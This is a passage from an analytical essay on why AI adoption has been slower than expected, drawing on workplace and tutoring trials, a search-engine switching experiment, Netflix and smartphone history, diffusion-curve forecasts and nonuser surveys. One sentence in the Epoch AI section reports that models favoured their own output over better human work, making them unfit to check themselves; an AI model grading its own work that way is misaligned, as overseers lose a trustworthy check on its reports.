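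Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employers were reorganizing tasks around AI, with new work in producing content, checking what AI produces and fitting it into existing systems. Only an employer can make these changes, much like the meetings in the Copilot trial.

*When Less Is More* (2026) reports that one company gave its staff access to an AI assistant on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, 14.8% of them had asked it at least one question. The company later required staff to use the assistant, and a large share of those who had never used it then tried it.

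The 14.8% is a useful correction to the 90% who tried Copilot, because Microsoft's participants had joined a trial and received a scarce license, while this company just made its assistant available. Access alone can leave most ordinary staff's behavior unchanged, at least for the first month.

Ordering employees to use the program evidently gets them to open it. The figures cover only employees who were subject to the order, so there is no exempt group to compare them with. The larger problem is that the value of the new use is uncertain. *When Less Is More* treats a first query as a trial of the tool rather than a sign of daily use, and asks whether employees were generating activity to meet the target.

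### Two trials of AI tutors

Schools can set aside time for AI, which offices rarely do. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial with students who were behind in math at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Within each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two grades to spend their daily remedial session on Khan Academy, a website for practicing math, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. That gave 28 groups with the tutor and 25 that continued with their usual remedial lessons. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but does not supply the answer.

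Students practiced on the site as their timetable required, for about 30 minutes a week, compared with almost no time in the other grades. Talking to the tutor, Khanmigo, was optional, and students did it little. In the second year, 96% of students messaged it at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practiced. The median student asked for help in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake.

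Most of the students' messages to Khanmigo were brief. About 39% were bare answers to its questions, 24% were clicks on a suggested prompt, and fewer than 15% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 9% were off topic, including requests for jokes. These figures cover 563 students who had the tutor and are not a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

The schools had already removed the usual obstacles by making the tutor free, giving students time for it every day, and having a teacher in the room. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that so few students asked for help may be partly due to reliance on routine, reluctance to seek help, and a preference for avoiding immediate effort. Students who mainly want the session to end also have a good reason to avoid a tutor that answers a question with another question.

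Students still in the remedial program did not talk to Khanmigo more often as they became familiar with it. Between the fall of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they increased their practice from 42 to 48 minutes a week, but their conversations with Khanmigo stayed at about 2.6 a week.

On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, open by itself when a page loaded, so students no longer had to click an icon. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. They only compared use before and after the change, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people will use an agent more just because it is easier to open. Students still had to think of something to say. Khan Academy has since made a more thorough redesign, in which Khanmigo becomes active during practice, but it came too late for the trial.

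Chalkbeat quotes Oreopoulos as saying that the technology is ready for a keen student, but most students "don't use it that way." Another AI tutor did worse. According to LA School Report, Stanford researchers found that students used it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, though they were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions.

Teachers played a larger part in a trial in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which included 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 classrooms. The classrooms were in 12 schools, according to Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026). Half of the classrooms got Gemini, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Google asked their teachers to build Gemini's Guided Learning feature into half of the week's lessons for eight weeks, or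 12 hours in all. Google reports 69% uptake, more than it had expected.

That figure is comparable with Tennessee's 96% only if Google's threshold was as low as a single message. The more important difference is that the Tennessee teachers supervised the session but let each student choose whether to use the tutor, while the teachers in Sierra Leone were supposed to make Gemini part of the lesson.

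The two trials also differ in country, product and length, so they don't establish that teachers made the difference. Eight weeks may be too short for the novelty to wear off, and Google was testing its own product. A proper test would keep the software the same and vary only the support. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports such a test in 83 Indian schools. All of them had Khan Academy, though as practice software and not as an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low also cite an American experiment by Robinson and colleagues, in which encouragement from human tutors increased children's use of a literacy platform. So organized support probably can increase use, but how much of the uptake in Sierra Leone it explains is unknown.

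### Paying Google users to try Bing

Altman also used "inertia" to mean that people keep buying from the same company. The trials above do not test this, because they offered people a new tool without requiring them to give up an old one. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) does test it, in an experiment with 2,354 people who search the web on desktop computers. Before the experiment, 96% of them used Google for most of their searches.

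People might stay with Google because they prefer it, because switching is a nuisance, because they never think about switching, or because they misjudge its rival, Bing. To separate these reasons, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group, in which nothing changed, or to one of three groups that each got a different intervention. A browser extension recorded their searches for the next two months. The table shows the results for participants who started with Google.

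| Group | What the researchers did | Switched to Bing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted and helped them set it up | 1.2% | No further push |
| Paid trial | Offered $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked again | 58% | 33% of the switchers chose to keep Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to switch for two days, then left people alone | 81% | Bing's share among the switchers was 46% after two months |

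People in the first group had to think about the question and got help with the settings, so neither inattention nor the hassle of changing settings could keep them from switching. Almost all chose Google. On its own, this result would suggest that people simply like Google better.

The paid trial complicates that, because a third of those who accepted the money wanted to keep Bing once they were free to choose. The main difference between the paid group and the first group was two weeks of using Bing. When the researchers asked people who had kept Bing why, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had gotten used to it, so they had preferred Google partly because they did not know Bing.

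The last group shows the effect of inattention. Nobody reminded these people to switch back when the two days were up. Bing's share among them fell to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of the people who had stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy. So roughly a fifth of everyone who took the money was still using Bing at the end out of something like habit.

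This time inertia kept people with the newcomer. People tend to stay with whatever is already installed, which can be a new product as well as the old way of doing things that Altman describes. Inertia may therefore be very helpful to a company that can make its AI the default.

Preference was still the main reason people used Google. Allcott and colleagues used the results to build a model of the market, in which the effort of switching hardly matters but 34% of users are persistently inattentive. In the model, removing inattention, effort and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, so about three-quarters of people would still use Google. Making Bing the default in every browser would win it far more users but cost the average consumer $73 a year, because many would be stuck with a search engine they like much less.

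The researchers also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. People noticed and rated it lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be chance, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. If users of AI tools respond as weakly to quality, a smarter model alone will not win many people over, contrary to Altman's belief that everything else follows from better models.

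But switching search engines requires less change than adopting an AI agent. Someone who moves from Google to Bing still types a few words and reads a list of links, whereas someone who gives an agent an inbox has to decide which messages it may answer and then whether to trust its replies. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why software companies kept their customers after GPT-4 than about why people still work as they did before. The participants were also richer and better educated than American adults overall, and switching may be harder on a phone.

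### How long a push lasts

In the search experiment, the researchers kept tracking people after the payment stopped. The AI trials mostly measured use while people still had the tool and were in the setting that encouraged its use, so they cannot show whether people would have kept using it on their own. In the Copilot trial, use held steady for months after the initial surge of interest, but most license holders did not open the tool in a given week.

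Use can also grow over time. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, in which customer service workers got an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. They used it more as the trial went on, and increasingly accepted its suggestions without changing them. Newer workers used it more, as the habit explanation predicts, but so did workers with lower customer ratings and longer chats, who may just have needed more help.

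The contrast with Khanmigo probably comes from the kind of work. Workers who answer customers do the same job many times a day, so they soon find out whether the suggestions are any good. A Tennessee student had to come up with a question each time, and then had more thinking to do. Alibaba's result fits the idea that people get used to AI gradually, but only where it helps with something they already have to do.

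Researchers have isolated inattention and unfamiliarity more cleanly than the other obstacles in these trials, but they did so with search engines. For AI, the Danish experiment suggests that a lack of information about time savings is unlikely to be the main obstacle, and the student trial shows that permission and an account together can matter a great deal. The need to coordinate with colleagues could plausibly explain the Copilot results, but nobody has tested this directly. AI use is much higher where employers encourage it, but the effect of encouragement will remain uncertain until somebody assigns it at random.

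None of the AI trials isolates the kind of habit that Altman described in himself, but the paid trial of Bing suggests a way to do it. Researchers could pay people to let an agent handle their email for a month, then stop paying and ask whether they want to keep it. If many kept the agent, unfamiliarity had been holding them back. If they chose to go back to handling email themselves, the agent was probably not good enough. If they said they wanted to keep the agent but were scrolling through their inbox again by the following week, the cause would be habit.

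## How long earlier technologies took

Altman explained the pace of AI adoption by pointing to the move from Blockbuster to Netflix and the spread of smartphones. Company filings show how fast people switched to Netflix and some of what slowed them down. Surveys show how long smartphones took to spread after the iPhone came out.

### Netflix and Blockbuster

Netflix opened its website in April 1998 and at first rented and sold DVDs one at a time, according to Netflix's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2003). It started a monthly subscription in September 1999. From February 2000, subscribers could rent as many movies as they liked for $19.95 a month, with no due dates or late fees. The table adds later figures from Blockbuster's *Form 10-K* (2005), The Washington Times' *Blockbuster files bankruptcy protection* and Netflix's *Form 10-K* for 2010.

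| Date | Netflix | Blockbuster | US television households with a DVD player |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | Starts renting DVDs by mail | | |
| September 1999 | Starts subscriptions | | |
| End of 1999 | 107,000 subscribers | | |
| End of 2000 | 292,000 | | |
| End of 2001 | 456,000 | | |
| End of 2002 | 857,000 | | 34% |
| End of 2004 | | About 9,100 stores, its peak | 65% |
| September 2010 | About 15 million | Files for bankruptcy | |
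| End of 2010 | 20 million | | |

Altman was born in 1985 and grew up near St. Louis, so the drives to school he remembers probably took place between 2001 and 2003. At the end of 2002, only about a third of households had a set-top DVD player, though some computers and game consoles could also play DVDs. Netflix (2003) cites a different estimate of 54% ownership by May 2003. Netflix never carried videotapes, so on either estimate, many of the people Altman saw at Blockbuster could not have used it without buying a new machine.

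Slow mail delivery was another obstacle for Netflix. In early 2003, it had shipping centers in 18 metropolitan areas, not including St. Louis. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where DVDs arrived in one or two days, only 3.8% of households subscribed, though that was about four times the national rate. Faster delivery probably explains some of that difference, but the Bay Area was also Netflix's home and had many people who liked new technology.

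Some of them had a good financial reason not to subscribe. If a shop charged $4 a rental, a household had to watch five movies a month before a Netflix subscription paid for itself. But Netflix offered more than 14,500 titles, while the average large video store had fewer than 3,000 DVDs.

About 90% of people who took a free trial of Netflix became paying subscribers, which suggests that unfamiliarity had kept people away, as it kept some Google users from Bing. But Netflix enrolled them automatically unless they canceled, so inertia favored staying. Many also left later. Netflix signed up 1.14 million new trial subscribers in 2002, yet its total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly 700,000 people must have tried the new way of renting and quit by the end of the year.

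Netflix told investors that many people used several services, and might rent from Blockbuster, buy a DVD at Wal-Mart and subscribe to Netflix in the same month. A busy Blockbuster therefore did not show that its customers had rejected Netflix.

By 2004, people were turning away from video rental shops, often to buy DVDs rather than to join Netflix. Blockbuster had more stores than ever, but its rental business was already shrinking. Studios had priced DVDs low enough for ordinary people to buy, and in a year Americans' spending on buying movies rose from about $13.5 billion to $16.0 billion, while spending on rentals fell from $8.2 billion to $8.0 billion. Video shop customers could evidently change their habits quickly when they could buy a cheap disc at a supermarket.

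People also took to DVDs by mail when Blockbuster offered them. Blockbuster launched its online service in 2004 and early the next year reported more than 750,000 subscribers, a number Netflix had needed about three years to reach. Blockbuster had an easier start, because far more homes had DVD players by then and Netflix had already made the idea familiar. Still, its success fits Altman's remark that people keep buying from the same company better than it fits the idea that they resist new ways of doing things.

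Blockbuster's late fees are the best evidence that habit slowed the switch to Netflix. According to Herald-Standard's *Blockbuster plans to end late fees*, Blockbuster projected that keeping the fees would have added $250 million to $300 million to its 2005 operating income. Netflix had offered rentals without late fees for five years, so many customers were still paying a charge they could have avoided. S&P Global Ratings' *Blockbuster Inc. Ratings Lowered; Outlook Negative* gave the income lost by dropping the fees as one reason for downgrading the company's debt.

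That debt was a major cause of the bankruptcy. Blockbuster had lost $1.1 billion since the beginning of 2008, and interest on $920 million of debt left it little money for growth, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Blockbuster tells Hollywood studios it's preparing for mid-September bankruptcy* (2010). Its managers had also made costly choices, such as turning down a chance to buy Netflix for $50 million in 2000. In 2007, they let online customers exchange DVDs for free rentals in Blockbuster's shops, which was popular but lost money. A new chief executive then ended the offer and raised prices, and the online service's rapid growth ended.

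Redbox, which rented DVDs from machines, also took customers. It had 26,900 machines by mid-2010, The Washington Times reported. Redbox customers still went out and came home with a disc, so the company grew without asking people to change their habits much.

The 11 years between Netflix's first subscriptions and Blockbuster's bankruptcy are therefore a poor measure of how long habits last. Much of the delay in the first few years happened because households lacked DVD players and the mail was slow. Blockbuster's debts had a large effect on when it went bankrupt, and by then Netflix was also streaming shows, a different product from the one Altman remembers. Habit probably accounts for some of the time in between, but the filings don't show how much.

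### From the Treo to the iPhone

People waited longer for the right product than the four years between Altman's Palm Treo and the iPhone's release in June 2007. 9to5Mac says that many people in technology owned pocket devices made by Nokia or running Windows CE or PalmOS from the mid-1990s, and that the iPhone turned smartphones into a mass-market product.

Smartphones also took years to reach most American adults. Pew's surveys found that 35% owned one in 2011 and 56% in 2013, so ownership passed half about five or six years after 2007. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) puts "mobile technologies" above 60% worldwide by 2020, but that figure is coarse and covers more than smartphones.

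The iPhone's launch thus began a rise in adoption that lasted years. At launch the phone cost at least $499, worked on only one American network and had no App Store, which Apple added in 2008. Many people also waited until their old phone wore out or their contract ended. A new AI product that runs on existing phones and computers would avoid some of these delays, but the device OpenAI is planning would not.

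Few people had a smartphone before the iPhone, but about half of American adults already use chatbots. The smartphone comparison fits AI agents better, since most people haven't tried one yet.

### Computers and the internet

The personal computer and the internet allow a more systematic comparison. Bick and colleagues modeled their survey on questions that the US government's Current Population Survey had asked about computers since 1984 and about the internet since 2001. For the internet's first years, they used estimates from the International Telecommunication Union. They dated each technology from its first mass-market version: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022.

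| Technology | Early adoption | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years |
| Internet | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years |
| Generative AI | 45% after 2 years | 62% after about 3.5 years |

The 45% comes from the published version of the paper, in which Bick and colleagues revised an earlier estimate of 39%. On these figures, generative AI took three and a half years to reach the level of adoption that the internet reached in seven.

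The starting dates are debatable, and Bick's team chose theirs partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the PC look even slower. Counting AI from the writing and image tools that companies sold before ChatGPT would narrow its lead by a year or two, but AI would still be ahead.

A more serious objection is that AI was easier to start using. In the 1980s, people had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer at home, and the early internet required a modem and a paid subscription. Anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free. Bick and colleagues raise this point themselves. Anthropic also says AI spread fast partly because it runs on existing digital equipment and requires no special training.

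The figures for work and home support the objection. In the 2025 version of the paper, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, and 25% used a computer at work after three. Outside work, the rates were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. Office workers in 1984 did not usually pay for their work computers, so cost held individuals back mainly at home, which is where AI's big lead appears. But early home computers also had fewer uses, and the question about computers covered only use at home, while the one about AI covers use anywhere outside the job. In the published version of the paper, AI is ahead at work too.

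*Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, by the polling company Verasight, reports that AI has spread about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones did in the 1990s. Its AI figure counts anyone who used an AI tool at least once in the past month. Buying a television was a much larger commitment than asking a chatbot one question, so the ratios are weak evidence of how readily people change their behavior.

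A fairer test would compare AI with another free service that ran on devices people already had, such as a search engine or a social network. The existing comparisons are still good evidence that AI adoption is not slow by historical standards. But they only weakly suggest that people change their habits more easily than they used to, because starting to use AI required less of them than starting to use the earlier technologies did.

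### The electric motor

A technology can also spread long before it changes how people work. The best-known account of such a delay is the economist Paul David's "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), which tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. David compared them with electric power, which also had a slow start, as Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* recounts. The lightbulb dates from 1879, but only 3% of homes had electric lighting around 1900.

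In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Some machines had to stand close to the engine, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. According to History News Network, factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power and changed little else, and productivity barely improved.

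The gains from electricity came once owners redesigned their factories. They built on a single floor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and gave each worker a small motor they could start and stop themselves. Workers made more decisions, so they needed more training and different contracts. The large gains in American manufacturing came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first public power stations opened.

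An office that gives everyone a chatbot but keeps all its old procedures is like the factory that changed its power source but kept the old shaft. The Copilot trial partly fit this pattern, since workers got through their email faster but spent as much time in meetings as before.

In David's account, habit explains only a small part of the delay. A working factory was expensive to tear down, and nobody yet knew the best layout for a new one, so even an eager owner had good reasons to wait. Better motors alone would not have ended the delay, because manufacturers had to work out the new layouts for themselves. This suggests that companies could still change slowly even if OpenAI improved its products a great deal.

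The analogy cannot show that AI will bring large gains, because the same argument could be made for any technology that has achieved little so far, including one that will never achieve much. It is also a poor guide to timing. A company can reorganize its software and its staff's duties without a new building, though it may still have to retrain people and rewrite their contracts.

### The diffusion curve

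Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow at first, because few people have the thing and can show it to others. It speeds up as more people see it in use, then slows again when most of those who want it have it. The usual formula is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the adoption rate at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share of people who will ever adopt. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and e is about 2.718. The ratio of people who have adopted to those who will but haven't yet, A/(K − A), grows by the same factor every year.

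Gottfried and colleagues report that chatbot use rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. If everyone eventually adopts, K is 100%, and the ratio of users to non-users rose from 33/67, or 0.49, to 49/51, or 0.96. It grew by a factor of 1.95 in 1.5 years, so r is ln(1.95)/1.5, or about 0.45 a year. At 90% adoption, the ratio is 90/10, or 9. Getting from 0.96 to 9 would take ln(9/0.96)/0.45, or about 5.0 years.

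If only 70% of adults will ever use a chatbot, the ratios become 33/37 and 49/21, and r rises to about 0.64. Adoption then reaches 90% of that ceiling, or 63% of adults, in about 2.1 years.

A ceiling between the two is also plausible. In the same survey, 40% of non-users, or about 20% of all adults, said they were "not at all likely" to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. If none of them ever uses one, the ceiling is about 80%. But the question covered only one year, and some of them may change their minds.

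| Ceiling | Predicted rate in February 2027 | Nine tenths of the ceiling | When adoption gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of adults | 60% | 90% | Early 2031 |
| 80% | 58% | 72% | Spring 2029 |
| 70% | 57% | 63% | Spring 2028 |

The same two surveys could support a forecast that chatbots have five years of strong growth ahead, or a forecast that the growth will be nearly over in two. Pew's next survey might not show which is right, because the highest and lowest predictions for February 2027 are only three points apart, and the 2026 survey had a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 points.

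Small changes to the inputs also change the estimates. Treating 2024 and 2026 as two full years apart gives 6.7 years for the 100% ceiling and 2.8 years for the 70% ceiling. Pew's wording was looser in 2024, and if only 28% of adults were current users then, the 5.0 years would shrink to 3.7.

Such a forecast would have been badly wrong for the internet. Internet adoption was 20% in year two and 60% in year seven. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 90% in year 12. In the data that Bick and colleagues use, adoption took about two decades to rise from 60% to 90%, rather than the five years the curve predicts.

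Bick and colleagues have eight quarterly figures for working-age adults, which help a little in estimating the ceiling. An S-curve with a 70% ceiling, drawn through the first and last figures, runs as much as three percentage points above the ones in between, while an S-curve with a 100% ceiling stays within two. A 70% ceiling therefore looks too low for this group, though it could still be right for Pew's, which includes people over 65. But the figures don't yet show the bend that would reveal the ceiling. A straight line fits them about as well as the curve with a 100% ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

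## Whether habit is the cause

How much further AI adoption will rise depends partly on why nonusers don't use it. If they have no use for it, adoption may not rise much further, but if they are only slow to change, most of them will start in time. Pollsters and statistical agencies have asked nonusers for their reasons, and the answers depend heavily on which options the questionnaire offered.

### What non-users say

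In February 2026, Pew asked American adults who never use chatbots about five possible reasons for not using them. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% called lack of interest a major reason. The shares for the other reasons were 54% for worry about personal information, 45% for doubt about accuracy, 29% for not knowing how to use a chatbot and 3% for being judged by others.

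Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, reports in *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) that a third of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months in 2025. Asked for their main reason for not using it, 64% of the others said they didn't feel the need, 14% weren't sure how to use the tools, 9% didn't know about them and 7% had privacy or security concerns.

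Privacy appears eight times as important in Pew's American survey as in Eurostat's, probably in large part because the surveys ask the question differently. Someone who has no interest in chatbots and also worries about personal data can give both reasons in Pew's survey but only one in Eurostat's.

The Census Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not, and let them choose several reasons. In North Carolina, 63% said AI was not applicable to their business, 22% lacked knowledge of it, 22% had privacy or security concerns, 13% thought the technology wasn't mature enough, 7% cited cost and 6% cited a lack of skilled staff (Smith, 2026, *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI*). About 56% of the state's firms had no plans to use AI, so more than a third of all firms there consider it not applicable. The state closely tracks the country on the survey's main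 measures of AI use, according to Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*.

Gallup's results are the most useful for testing Altman's claim, because they cover workers whose employers already provide AI. Among those who don't use it, 46% said they preferred to keep working the way they do now, according to Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*. Workers could give more than one reason; 43% named data privacy, security or compliance, 43% were ethically opposed to AI, and 39% did not believe it could help with their work. Semafor's *Why your employees aren’t using AI* adds that workers mentioned feeling unprepared and fearing they would be replaced.

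The table puts the four surveys side by side. A dash means that there is no published figure for that reason.

| Survey | No interest or no use | Privacy or security | Don't know enough | Doubts about quality | Cost | Prefer current way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues: US adults, major reasons | 60% | 54% | 29% | 45% | – | – |
| Eurostat: EU residents, main reason | 64% | 7% | 14% | – | – | – |
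| Smith: North Carolina firms, any reason | 63% | 22% | 22% | 13% | 7% | – |
| Kemp: US workers with AI available, any reason | 39% | 43% | – | – | – | 46% |

Many firms that call AI "not applicable" to their business may well be right. Nationally, 38% of information businesses use AI, compared with 9% in construction and 5% in agriculture. But a chatbot can help a roofing company write estimates and chase unpaid invoices, and an owner who knows little about AI will have trouble judging whether it applies.

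The number of people who name an obstacle is also a poor guide to how much it holds them back. Euronews (2026) reports that 10.5% of EU businesses with 50 to 249 employees cited a lack of technical expertise as an obstacle. The share was highest in Denmark, Germany and Finland, even though Denmark and Finland usually lead the EU in AI adoption. Firms may discover what expertise they lack only when they try to use AI.

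### Why habit may go unreported

Gallup's survey is the only one of these with a published figure for a reason like habit, and that reason was the most common among the non-users. Pew did not offer such a reason as an option, so its results can't show that habit is rare.

Even when a survey lists habit as an answer, people may not recognize it in themselves. They notice an obstacle such as a ban or a wrong answer when they run into it, but habit can keep them from considering the alternative. Someone who has planned every vacation with guidebooks might truthfully tell Eurostat that they feel no need for a chatbot, because the guidebooks have always been good enough. Altman began describing his own old routines only after Senra asked whether he resisted OpenAI's products.

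People may also prefer to cite a more respectable reason, such as privacy, than to say they never got around to trying AI. But many of the people who stayed with Bing in the search experiment admitted to forgetfulness or laziness, so this effect has limits.

The opposite error is also possible, because people can prefer their current way of working for reasons other than habit. Fortune (2026) describes a lawyer, Bloch, who tried AI for legal research and found that even tools built for lawyers made things up. If she told Gallup that she preferred her current way of working, she would be reporting a judgment about quality.

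Gallup's figures provide a rough minimum for how many people prefer their current way of working for reasons other than believing AI can't help them. Among infrequent users at organizations with AI, 36% preferred their current way of working, and 22% did not believe AI could assist with what they do. Even if all of the 22% also preferred their current way, at least 14% preferred it without calling AI unhelpful. Among non-users, the same subtraction gives 7%. These people could still have had ethical or privacy objections, so not all of them are clear cases of habit.

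### Habit and design

Altman blamed both habit and unfinished products, and survey evidence gives him some support. In earlier surveys, the arrival of new users may have hidden any increase in use among existing ones. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) tracks the same workers from 2023 to early 2026, using Gallup's panel of more than 30,000 employees. The share who used AI frequently rose from under 10% to over 27%, and since 2024 the growth has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones rather than from first-time users.

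The habit explanation predicts a slow rise in use among people who have already started. The same rise would also happen if the tools kept getting better, and they did.

Habit explains the differences between ranks less well. In organizations that provide AI, 67% of leaders use it at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees who don't manage anyone. Yet leaders have usually worked longer and had more time to form fixed habits. Kemp points out that their work involves more writing, planning and analysis, which suits AI, so the type of work seems to matter more here than how long people have had their routines.

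Evidence from age has the same problem. In the EU, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 use AI, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74, as one would expect if old habits were the obstacle. But many of the youngest group are students with coursework to do, and most of the oldest have retired. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a study of 7,209 American adults, also found that use declines with age, but that among non-users the main predictors of deliberately resisting AI were sex and race.

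Gallup found that 88% of workers who strongly agreed that AI fits well with the systems they use were frequent users, compared with 55% of those who did not strongly agree. Better integration could explain the difference, but people who use a tool every day also learn how to fit it into their work and may then rate the fit more highly. In the clearest test of a small design change, making the Khanmigo tutor open by itself had no detectable effect on how often students wrote to it.

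### Missing abilities

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejected the idea that AI is already capable and people are slow to adopt it. He called blaming slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models lacking abilities that most work requires.

Patel compared adopting AI with hiring people. Companies hire all the time, although it is hard to tell a good candidate from a bad one and a mistake is expensive. An AI with a human worker's abilities would be much easier to hire. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and a company that was happy with one copy could start another without an interview. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies should be willing to spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. Because they spend far less, Patel concluded that existing AI can't do that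 work.

Patel thinks AI models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. He described a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many small tasks like this, so training a model for each would not be worthwhile, whereas a person learns them from a few corrections.

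Patel gave an example from his own work two months later, in his interview with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he had spent years building AI tools for tasks such as finding the best clips in a transcript. Models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, he said, but he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people.

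This looks just like Altman's inbox from the outside, but Altman blames his own psychology, while Patel blames the model. Records of their behavior could not show which of them is right, or whether both are.

Patel's argument is weakest where it infers low ability from low spending. AI companies compete on price, so a model that could do a $100,000 job might sell for a small fraction of that, and anyone judging the model by its maker's revenue would underestimate it. Hiring people is also easier than Patel acknowledges, because companies already have contracts, personnel departments and a settled understanding of who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake, while they are still working these things out for AI agents.

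AI's missing abilities also can't explain why nearly all of OpenAI's staff use Codex while hardly any ChatGPT users with personal accounts do. Patel could answer that programmers are unusual because a codebase contains most of what a newcomer has to learn. That answer is less convincing for OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters, who also switched to Codex.

Patel has since shortened his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include how fast AI has advanced in mathematics and how much AI companies already use it in their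 own research.

Patel kept his account of why today's models do so little of the world's work. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He called it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He still thinks this obstacle exists, but he now expects it to go away much sooner.

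### Leading models on real work

A trial by Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, supports Patel on this point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch reports that it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

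In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer could not safely use the same model to check its work. Two Claude models, however, reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out after Altman's interview with Senra, in which he said AI had all the technological pieces. The models he had in mind in August were presumably no better than Astra at this kind of work. Some of what he attributed to a missing product was therefore probably due to the models' limited ability.

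The trial also suggests why people in the industry expected too much. Astra and Fable score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), but they were 17 points apart on real tasks. A forecaster who relied on the benchmarks could easily have overestimated what a customer would get out of Astra, and then blamed the customer for the shortfall.

Still, Epoch tested whole pieces of professional research, which few people need. A chatbot that falls well short of an Epoch analyst can still draft a letter to a landlord. Work that is 80% good enough may also save time, if someone can find the bad part faster than they could do the job themselves. The trial helps explain why few people hand entire jobs to AI, but it explains very little about why half of American adults never use a chatbot.

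### Fast, with delays

When Patel put the "cope" argument to him, Amodei answered that diffusion is real and not due only to the models' limitations. He expects AI to spread "much faster than previous technologies have, but not infinitely fast".

His best evidence was the adoption of Claude Code. The tool is easy to set up, and developers at large companies have as much reason to use it as developers at startups. Yet individual developers and startups adopt each new product many months sooner. At a large company, lawyers have to approve it and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. Gaps in the product's abilities can't easily account for the delay, because the product and the occupation are the same in both settings.

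The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei* sides with Amodei and says the main barrier to adopting Claude Code is getting people to "take the plunge" and install it. Habit may explain their reluctance, but so could doubt that the effort will be worthwhile.

Amodei also pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. That growth shows that paying customers moved quickly, but not how many there were or how much they changed the way they work.

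His position is hard to disprove because almost any pace between instant and slow fits it. When he was asked how long extremely capable AI would take to bring in trillions of dollars, he said it could take one or two years, and that he could stretch it to five, though he was skeptical of that. He had a business reason to keep the range wide, since he was explaining why Anthropic had not bought more computing power. He also partly agreed with Patel, saying that models had to become more reliable at operating a computer and that this was one of the things holding up their use.

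### Organizations and institutions

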